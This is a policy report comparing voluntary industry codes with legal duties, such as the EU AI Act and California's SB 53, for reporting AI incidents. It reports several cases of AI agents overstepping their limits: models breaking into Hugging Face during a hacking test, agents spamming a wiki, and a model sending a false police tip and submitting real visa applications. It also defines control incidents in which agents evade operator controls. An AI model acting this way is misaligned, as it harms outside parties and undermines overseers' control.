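# Voluntary industry codes and legal duties for reporting AI incidents

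## What incident reporting is for and how the two approaches differ

AI incident reporting means telling someone outside a company that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. The recipient may be a regulator, an affected business, other AI developers or the public. Companies report either because they have promised to, under codes they write or sign, or because a law requires them to.

In July 2026, OpenAI said that its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in the week before, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The case raises the question of whom a company must tell about such an event, and how soon. California already had a reporting law, SB 53, but the state said that the break-in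 did not meet the law's threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. On that reading, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell anyone.

Whether that outcome is a defect depends on what reporting is supposed to achieve. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives four aims: early warning of harmful patterns, accountability of the companies that supply AI systems, timely correction by the authorities, and public trust. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses two, learning and accountability. Wei and Heim reviewed nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals, and found that few reporting systems serve both aims, because the two require conflicting designs. An engineer who expects a fine for what she reports will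 tend to keep quiet, which prevents others from learning from the incident. Much of the debate over voluntary codes and legal duties is about this conflict.

### Incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm. One of the Commission's examples is a system that misreads a medical image, leading a physician to choose the wrong treatment, which harms the patient.

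A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the handbook of a public collection of reported cases, gives the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power.

A vulnerability is a weakness that may never lead to an event. A jailbreak reveals such a weakness by wording a request so that it gets a model past its safeguards. After two years of running the database, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) had a backlog of reports about risks that had not yet led to harm. They then took the distinction between vulnerabilities and incidents from computer security, and the database now files such reports as "issues", separately from incidents.

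Most official definitions require that harm has occurred. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definition the OECD now uses, in which an AI incident is an event that leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Near misses are classed separately as "AI hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads directly or indirectly to any of four listed kinds of grave harm. The Act does not define "incident" on its own, as the Commission's draft guidance notes, and does not require companies to report less serious incidents.

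The AI Incident Database defines incidents more broadly, counting any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part. Its editors count a near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm, so they would usually not record one when a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down. California's law falls between the two approaches. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that one of the law's triggers, a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, can apply before anyone has been harmed.

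These differences in wording matter because near misses probably make up most of what there is to learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A rule that covered only harmful incidents would have missed about four-fifths of them. Nobody knows whether AI systems fail in similar proportions. If a model enters another firm's servers but does no damage there, the event is a hazard under the OECD's terms and hardly a serious incident under the EU's, while the AI Incident Database's editors would want to know who or what stopped the model.

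### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "incident reporting" for three different activities, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Activity | Purpose | Timing | Direction of flow |
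|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Collective learning and prevention | Continuous, whether or not anything has gone wrong | Many directions, among companies, researchers and governments |
| Incident reporting | Awareness and oversight | After a defined event, within a set time | One direction, usually from company to authority |
| Incident response | Containment and repair | Immediately, once someone has identified the incident | Depends on the case; the affected developer usually leads |

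In the case of the escaped model, the company shares information by warning other developers how the model got out, reports by notifying a government office, and responds by cutting the model's network access and helping the other firm secure its servers.

The Forum wants companies to share near misses and early warning signs mainly through voluntary channels. It argues that companies will say less in a sharing forum if what they say there triggers a legal duty to report, and that a duty with a broad trigger produces so many reports that serious ones are overlooked. Both points are reasonable, though the Forum's members would bear the burden of any wider duty. On the opposing side, Sidhu and colleagues cite researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who would make reporting compulsory for all incidents and near misses, and others who argue that harms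 too small to notice individually can become severe in aggregate. Wei and Heim find that near-miss systems are usually voluntary but need not be. They treat it as settled that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

Sharing warnings among companies cannot replace incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum states in its 2026 slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. A warning could therefore reach all six member companies without reaching a regulator or the firm whose servers the model entered.

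### Codes, duties and the ground between them

In this report, a code of conduct is a set of promises that companies write or sign by choice. Breaking those promises carries no legal penalty in itself. A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a named authority about defined events, usually within a set time.

Many arrangements combine voluntary codes with legal duties. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Much of the detail on how to meet this duty is in a Code of Practice that companies sign voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the Code's reporting times vary with the severity of the incident.

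California mixes the two approaches differently. Under SB 53, companies design and publish their own safety practices, which the law then requires them to follow. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this as a way to use the companies' expertise while public bodies check their claims, and they note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The two positions overlap, since Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to build its capacity for assessment and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

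Aviation combines the two approaches in a third way. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to an EU regulation that has both compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes names from the reports and protects the people who make them, so people can be required to report without being punished for it.

In the United States, the choice between voluntary codes and legal duties was still unsettled in the autumn of 2026. Companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework laid out by President Trump as California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. By then, OpenAI had asked California for a stronger law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

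### Coverage, speed and enforcement

Three yardsticks make it possible to compare a code with a law.

Coverage is the share of relevant events, companies and AI systems that an arrangement reaches, and it is easy to overestimate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey that leaves out the United States and China, examined 105 records on serious incident reporting. Only 27 were provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting; the other 78 were confirmed absences of such provisions. Of the United Kingdom's 44 provisions on general-purpose AI across the survey's four areas, two concerned incident reporting. Because a rule may exist but go unused, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has separate scores for whether there is an official channel, a legal obligation, inclusion of near misses and arrangements for passing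 information on. It also scores whether published records show that an authority has received or handled a report.

Speed is harder to pin down, because news of an incident passes through five stages and can stall at any of them:

1. **Event.** The AI system does the harmful or dangerous thing.
2. **Detection.** Somebody notices.
3. **Decision.** The company concludes that the event counts under the code or law.
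4. **First report.** The company tells the authority, or whoever else the arrangement names.
5. **Onward sharing.** The recipient passes the news to others who could act on it.

Legal deadlines for companies cover the decision to report an incident and the first report, but little else. Under the AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider of a high-risk system, the kind the Act regulates most closely because of where people use it, must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days, or 10 after a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" that affects people in several member states. These limits run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes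 aware of the incident, so they do not restrict how long an incident can go unnoticed.

That unregulated period can be long. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) dated the first probing of the site to May, nearly two months before the main break-in. Companies cannot count on automated monitors to shorten this period. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Once the national authority receives a report, Article 73 gives it seven days to take appropriate measures and requires it to notify the Commission immediately. The article has no provision for warning other developers, whose systems may have the same fault.

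*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume that the company already knows the root cause. This objection is much weaker where the law accepts an incomplete first report followed by a full one, as Article 73 does. For critical infrastructure, the Commission's draft guidance goes further and says the provider should send an initial report even if, after two days, it is still unclear whether the disruption is irreversible and therefore whether it counts as a reportable incident.

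A company that fails to report an incident may lose some of its reputation and the trust of other signatories under a voluntary code, whereas under a legal duty it may face a penalty if someone finds out. Enforcing a duty to report differs from holding a company liable for the incident itself. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) describes the state's November 2026 lawsuit, which alleges that poor safeguards led to the hack. Such lawsuits may make companies more careful, but they may also make them less willing to report incidents unless the law offers a safe harbour, a promise that nobody will use a good-faith report to punish or sue the company that made it.

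### The best case for each approach

The argument for voluntary reporting is that people speak more freely to someone who cannot fine them, and that companies can revise a code faster than a legislature can amend a law. Its best precedent is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes identifying details from the reports. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use them for enforcement. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard of voluntary systems. However, government agencies built the system and provide its protections, which an industry code cannot offer by itself.

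The argument for a legal duty is that it also reaches companies that would rather not report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers legally required to report file 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. They also cite a study of laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms that expected to have to disclose breaches protected their data better.

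### The kinds of evidence

No trial has directly compared voluntary codes with legal duties for AI, so the comparison has to draw on several kinds of evidence. The texts of the codes and laws show what companies have promised or are legally required to do, but not whether they do it. Economic models and experiments can isolate the conditions under which a firm gains by disclosing bad news, though only by simplifying the firm. Audits of AI companies compare conduct with promises, but rely mostly on what the companies chose to publish.

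Other industries have decades of results, but it is unclear how well they transfer. When American railways copied the aviation system, 23 of about 800 companies joined. Crash reporting for automated vehicles is a closer comparison, because it concerns AI systems and regulators replaced voluntary reports with a legal duty to report. The incidents of 2026 are the most direct evidence on frontier developers, but they are few and are known only because someone eventually disclosed them.

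## What the voluntary codes ask of companies

In July 2023, seven American AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The commitments did not specify which events a company should report, to which office or by when. The companies also agreed to set up or join a forum for sharing this information, and four of them launched the Frontier Model Forum that month.

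Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to define the risks it considered severe and to explain when it might choose not to release a model. Their written responses began to appear before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. There, the policy researcher Lisa Soder complained that companies had written "we may decide" or "we aim to decide" to inform governments where they thought it appropriate (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*). Such wording lets a company stay silent without breaking its promise. The responses were also hard to compare. Cohere, which develops AI for businesses, concentrated on privacy, security and the effects of its models across languages, while other companies wrote about more distant dangers.

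The G7 governments dealt with the comparison problem by giving every company the same questions. Their 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, including working towards sharing information and reporting incidents. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which companies describe how they carry out the code. According to Hersey, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic agreed before the launch to submit reports by 15 April. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) carries that date. The OECD has since begun piloting a second version of the framework.

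The OECD's reporting framework asks companies about their procedures for responding to incidents, and a company could answer the whole questionnaire fully and truthfully without mentioning a single incident. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, lists seven sections, the fourth of which covers incident management along with governance and staff training. The reports are public, but companies update them only once a year, by invitation. OECD staff check that the company has answered every question and that its links work, not whether the answers are true. A company that ignores the framework loses only its place on the OECD's list of participants, which is not an endorsement. Outsiders can still use the framework to see whether a company has a procedure for incidents.

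### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum's members went further in March 2025, when all of them signed an agreement to share warnings with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a deliberately narrow scope: risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. Members can share three kinds of information:

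- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws. These are ways to compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
- Threats. These are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including information on who the attackers may be and how they get in.
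- Capabilities of concern. These are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or operating autonomously.

The categories do not include incidents themselves. If a model escaped from a test, the developer could share details of the flaw that let it out, or the hacking skill it displayed, without disclosing that the model had then entered somebody else's servers. The other members would learn the technical lesson, which is the agreement's purpose, but not necessarily that anyone had suffered harm.

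Before the agreement, the Forum had tried a simpler arrangement for material that members were already publishing. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its reports on malicious users, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. The agreement extends this to confidential findings. For example, suppose one member discovers a wording that gets past a model's refusal to discuss dangerous pathogens. If the finding fits one of the three categories, the member can send it to the other companies through the Forum's private channel. Their safety teams can then try the same wording on their own models.

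The recipients are competitors, so the agreement limits what they may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing models, detecting threats and preparing for incidents, all of which must serve safety or security. The Forum also had to design the exchange to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which restricts what rival firms may tell each other.

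Governments are not part of this exchange, and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring what its members might share with them. Outside the Forum, many developers have their own individual voluntary channels to the US government, including to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared information of all three kinds, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum says the exchange helped members make their models safer. It also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions in biology or computer security that a researcher or an attacker might ask. It planned next to try sharing information with frontier developers that aren't members.

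The update gives no figures on how many warnings members sent, how long they waited before sending them or how often they chose to withhold information. It also describes no case in which a warning stopped an attack. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because publishing working jailbreaks would help people misuse models. But publishing the yearly number of warnings and the typical delay would not help attackers. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the six companies alert each other within hours or only exchange documents occasionally. The Forum says the agreement "enables" members to share, but mentions no deadline and no penalty for failing to do so.

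### The Forum's case for voluntary sharing

The Forum's fear that legal duties would make companies say less is part of a wider argument about trust. Companies share information because they expect something useful in return, and they will also hold back if they think a competitor would gain an advantage. The Forum defends its narrow categories in the same way, arguing that engineers will keep taking part if what they receive is relevant to their work. It also warns that if a law defines incidents vaguely, companies will interpret it differently and nobody will be able to compare their reports. It adds that receiving reports does not give an authority the staff or procedures to act on them.

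The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, took a similar position before a US House subcommittee in June 2026. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), he urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels, because building on trusted relationships is faster than founding new institutions. He asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to an agency could become public. Possible disclosure is an obstacle to sharing because a company may trust the official it is talking to and still worry about who will see the information later.

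These arguments are convincing for a weakness that nobody has yet exploited, but less convincing once a model has harmed an outsider, who needs to know even if the developer would rather not say. The Forum does not really dispute this, since it accepts in its brief that incident reporting with precise definitions has a role. A narrow legal duty to report could exist alongside a protected channel for everything else.

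Meserole also told the subcommittee that the hacking skills of the newest models followed a trend nearly two years old, yet policymakers had been only dimly aware of it. He concluded that the channels between industry and government need strengthening. A sceptic of voluntary reporting could reply that the companies were best placed to see the trend and that voluntary channels had not made policymakers aware of it. But much of the evidence Meserole cited was public, so officials may have had the information and given it too little attention. In that case, more reports, voluntary or compulsory, would not solve the problem.

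### OpenAI's framework for misalignment

Some misbehaviour does no measurable harm and reveals no flaw that competitors need to fix. In the summer of 2026, AI agents filled a disused wiki with posts. OpenAI confirmed the episode and promised a disclosure framework. It said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objected that OpenAI had already signed a standard with deadlines, the EU's Code of Practice, but conceded that posts on a wiki did not fit cleanly into any of that code's categories.

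OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which the company describes as voluntary, followed on 16 September. It sets out which examples of misalignment OpenAI will report, how the disclosure process works and what each report will include. Alongside the framework, OpenAI published six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour it had observed over the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company also began to introduce a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

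The framework covers misbehaviour that harmed nobody, which most official definitions of an AI incident exclude. Its reports are also public, unlike the warnings shared within the Forum. But it applies to only one company, which wrote the rules, decides which cases meet them and can change them. Some of the behaviour in the first six reports may have occurred months before the reports were published. Researchers who study how models go wrong can still use reports that arrive this late, but a business whose systems an agent is probing would need the information sooner.

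### The White House accord

Two weeks later, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for the most advanced AI. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia. Of these, xAI and Nvidia do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, while Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but are not among the six.

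The signatories of the "Super Intelligence" safety accord accepted four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and board scrutiny, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* also lists internal controls and describes the accord as voluntary. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

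Better controls should help a company notice incidents, and an outside auditor may find one that managers would have preferred to keep quiet. Neither replaces promptly notifying the firm whose systems a model has entered. An auditor who finds the incident months later can improve the developer's controls, but the victim will have had no chance to limit the damage.

Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Two developments could strengthen it. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the framework into binding regulation. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that, under the government's plan, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may permit the industry to establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could make reporting a condition of membership and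 discipline members that fail to report. Whether it did so would depend on its rules, which the companies would largely write.

### The task force's demand

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Clayton, to put the accord into practice. In early October, after Anthropic disclosed that models had taken unrequested actions during testing, the task force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Its leaders added that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated.

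This demand is not a legal order. Fischer and Presta, writing at the end of November, found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when their AI systems break out of their limits. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Ignoring the demand would displease some powerful officials, but would not by itself break a federal reporting law.

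"Immediately" is also ambiguous, because it could mean immediately after the event or immediately after its detection. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company noticed in late September. The police heard in early October, days or weeks after the detection but more than two months after the tip.

The government has other ways to put pressure on companies. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, describes the administration's embrace of legal liability to enforce AI safety. Hoefer explains that the prospect of liability can discourage candid reports because a good report records what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time, and a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same details.

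By November, administration officials had urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that volunteer reports of critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post on a software vendor's site. A memo in December gave agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reporting of cyber threats by easing liability, as Stan (2026) reported in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*. These measures resemble a partial safe harbour, since leniency by federal agencies does not stop a state or a private party from suing. The memo may also do little for a developer reporting model misbehaviour that did not involve hacking.

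The 2015 federal law behind the exchange of cyber threat information was due to expire in December, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, so the existing protection for sharing was in doubt.

The task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing the reporting process, which is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems at AI companies. When the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, it started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. In mid-November Michael was still working with companies on standard reporting protocols, according to Emergent.

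Officials also sought information from the victims of attacks. The task force's November meeting considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026). In July the government had announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Reports from victims would be a useful check on developers, since a bank may notice an intrusion that the developer has missed or has not mentioned. However, the bank may be unable to tell that the intruder was an AI system or whose system it was.

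### Federal practices for control incidents

The day after the task force's first meeting, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate advanced AI agents. NIST had started the groundwork earlier in the year. In *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) cite the federal AI Action Plan, which calls for adding AI to existing incident response procedures in government and industry.

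The practices include a definition, which the task force's demand lacks. A "super intelligence control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can share information about both with the three agencies.

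Unlike the OECD's definition of an AI incident, this one would cover a model that got out of its test environment and did nothing further. Hoefer applies the definition to one of Anthropic's disclosures, in which a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website. The episode looks like a control incident, though it was hardly a conventional cyber incident, since nobody had hacked the model and the department reported no compromise of its systems.

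The definition excludes events whose primary cause is an attacker, for example when an agent follows instructions that someone has hidden in a web page. It excludes jailbreaks for the same reason, although the Forum's agreement covers them and the task force wants to hear about them. The distinction makes sense for research, because following an attacker's instructions and disregarding the operator's are failures that need different fixes. It is harder to apply in the first hours after an incident, when the company may not yet know what caused the agent's behavior.

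The practices also say that, besides notifying the agencies, a company should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, reconstruct the agent's actions, find the root cause and strengthen its controls before it restarts the system. This could improve reports considerably, since a company without proper logs has little to report, however willing it is. Adoption is voluntary, so the agencies depend on companies to do this work and send them the results.

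### The codes compared

| Code | Coverage | Speed | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Seven companies at first; safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards | No deadline | Reputation only |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Sixteen companies at first; severe risks, as each company defines them | Companies decide whether and when to tell governments | Reputation only |
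| G7 code (2023) and OECD framework (2025) | Developers of advanced AI that choose to take part; procedures, not individual incidents | Yearly update | OECD checks that answers are complete, not that they are true |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Six members; vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | No published deadline or record of delays | No published penalty |
| OpenAI's misalignment framework, September 2026 | One company; unexpected or concerning model behaviour | First six reports covered the previous six months | OpenAI applies its own rules |
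| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies; internal controls, audits and board oversight | Continuing oversight, not notice after an event | "Morally binding"; White House considering legal force |
| Task force's demand, October 2026 | AI developers generally; breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents | "Immediately" | No federal reporting law behind it; political pressure and possible liability for the incident itself |
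| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, October 2026 | Companies that adopt them; control incidents and near misses in training and evaluation | Channels to three agencies, which companies use by choice | None; voluntary |

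## What the laws require companies to report

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents are newer and fewer than the voluntary codes. Wei and Heim found that only China and the EU had adopted such duties for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's follow in January 2027. A law's definition of an incident affects more cases than its deadline, because the deadline applies only to events that meet the definition.

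### Four kinds of harm in the EU

The AI Act contains two reporting duties, one for high-risk systems and one for the largest general-purpose models. Both depend on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

- someone's death or serious damage to their health
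- disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious damage to property or the environment

DLA Piper, a law firm, adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that companies have complained about having to build reporting procedures around them. Infringements of fundamental rights are probably the hardest to define. A recruitment system that marks down women's applications could qualify without injuring anyone. A leak of personal data arguably could too, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The list does not mention an AI system escaping its developer's control, so an escape counts only if it causes one of the four harms.

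### Article 73 and high-risk systems

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the member state where the incident occurred. The deadline is two, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause.

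The provider must then investigate without delay. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction matters more for AI than for most products, because a developer that retrains a faulty model before anyone else examines it may destroy the only means of reproducing the failure.

If a medical device contains AI, or if other EU legislation already imposes an equivalent reporting duty, Article 73 requires the provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights. Companies report other harms through the existing channels. This spares them from reporting the same death twice, but the AI authorities then depend on other regulators to learn about those harms.

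In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment did not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73, which is in a different chapter and so has applied since the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. But no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so on the most natural reading the duty is in force and does not yet apply to anyone.

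Even after that, coverage will grow slowly. The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. If even one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 and never redesigned could harm applicants for years without its provider having to report the harm under Article 73.

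The amendment also changed who receives some of the reports. If the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system that runs on it, the provider generally reports to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to a national authority. For example, a large AI developer selling a hiring tool based on its own model would report to the AI Office, while a start-up selling a similar tool based on someone else's model would report to a national authority. National authorities keep control in some areas, including critical infrastructure.

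Member states set the penalties for the systems they supervise. The AI Office can fine providers of the systems it supervises for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, which would include failing to report. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to answer a formal request for information or admit inspectors.

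### Article 55 and the largest models

For frontier developers, Article 55 matters more, because it already applies to the models they sell. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. This duty took effect in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers a year later, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The maximum fine is again 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

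The phrase "without undue delay" sets no fixed deadline. If a company took three weeks to report a death, it and the Commission could disagree about whether it needed that long to establish what its model had done. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not settle the question because, as the law firm Freshfields points out, it covers only Article 73.

The definition of a serious incident causes at least as much trouble as the timing. OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the Commission about the wiki that its agents had filled with posts. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found that none of the four harms in the definition clearly applied, because nobody had died, critical infrastructure had kept running, and no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental rights. The Commission did not name the article under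 which OpenAI had filed or say when the report arrived. Hennis suggests that a narrow reading of the law would have seemed inconsistent with the company's recent promise to disclose more. This is a reasonable guess about motive, and another company at a quieter time might have decided from the same definition that it did not need to file.

### Deadlines from the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice supplies the numbers that Article 55 lacks. Working-group chairs including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Commitment 9 of that chapter deals with serious incidents. The time allowed depends on the harm:

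| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches comes from the Code of Practice, although BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributes both it and the two-day limit to the AI Act. Article 73 of the Act has no five-day deadline, and Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches among its harms.

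Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If a developer reads about an attack on another firm and discovers weeks later that one of its own models was involved, the five days start upon that discovery. To shorten this delay, the Code requires companies to look for incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025), signatories must monitor outside sources such as press reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other third parties a clear way to report incidents to them.

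A first report can be incomplete. Companies report what they know, record what is missing, and can analyze root causes later, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Future of Life Institute says companies must send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports, whose fields match Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

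The AI Act never mentions near misses, but Hennis found them in three of the Code's measures, which require companies to take near misses into account when they identify risks, update their reports on a model and reassess their safety frameworks. A signatory must therefore learn from a near miss internally, but need not report it as an incident. Some information about near misses may still reach the AI Office, because a report on a serious incident must describe related patterns, which can include data on near misses.

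Most leading developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident deadlines. Meta publicly refused to sign.

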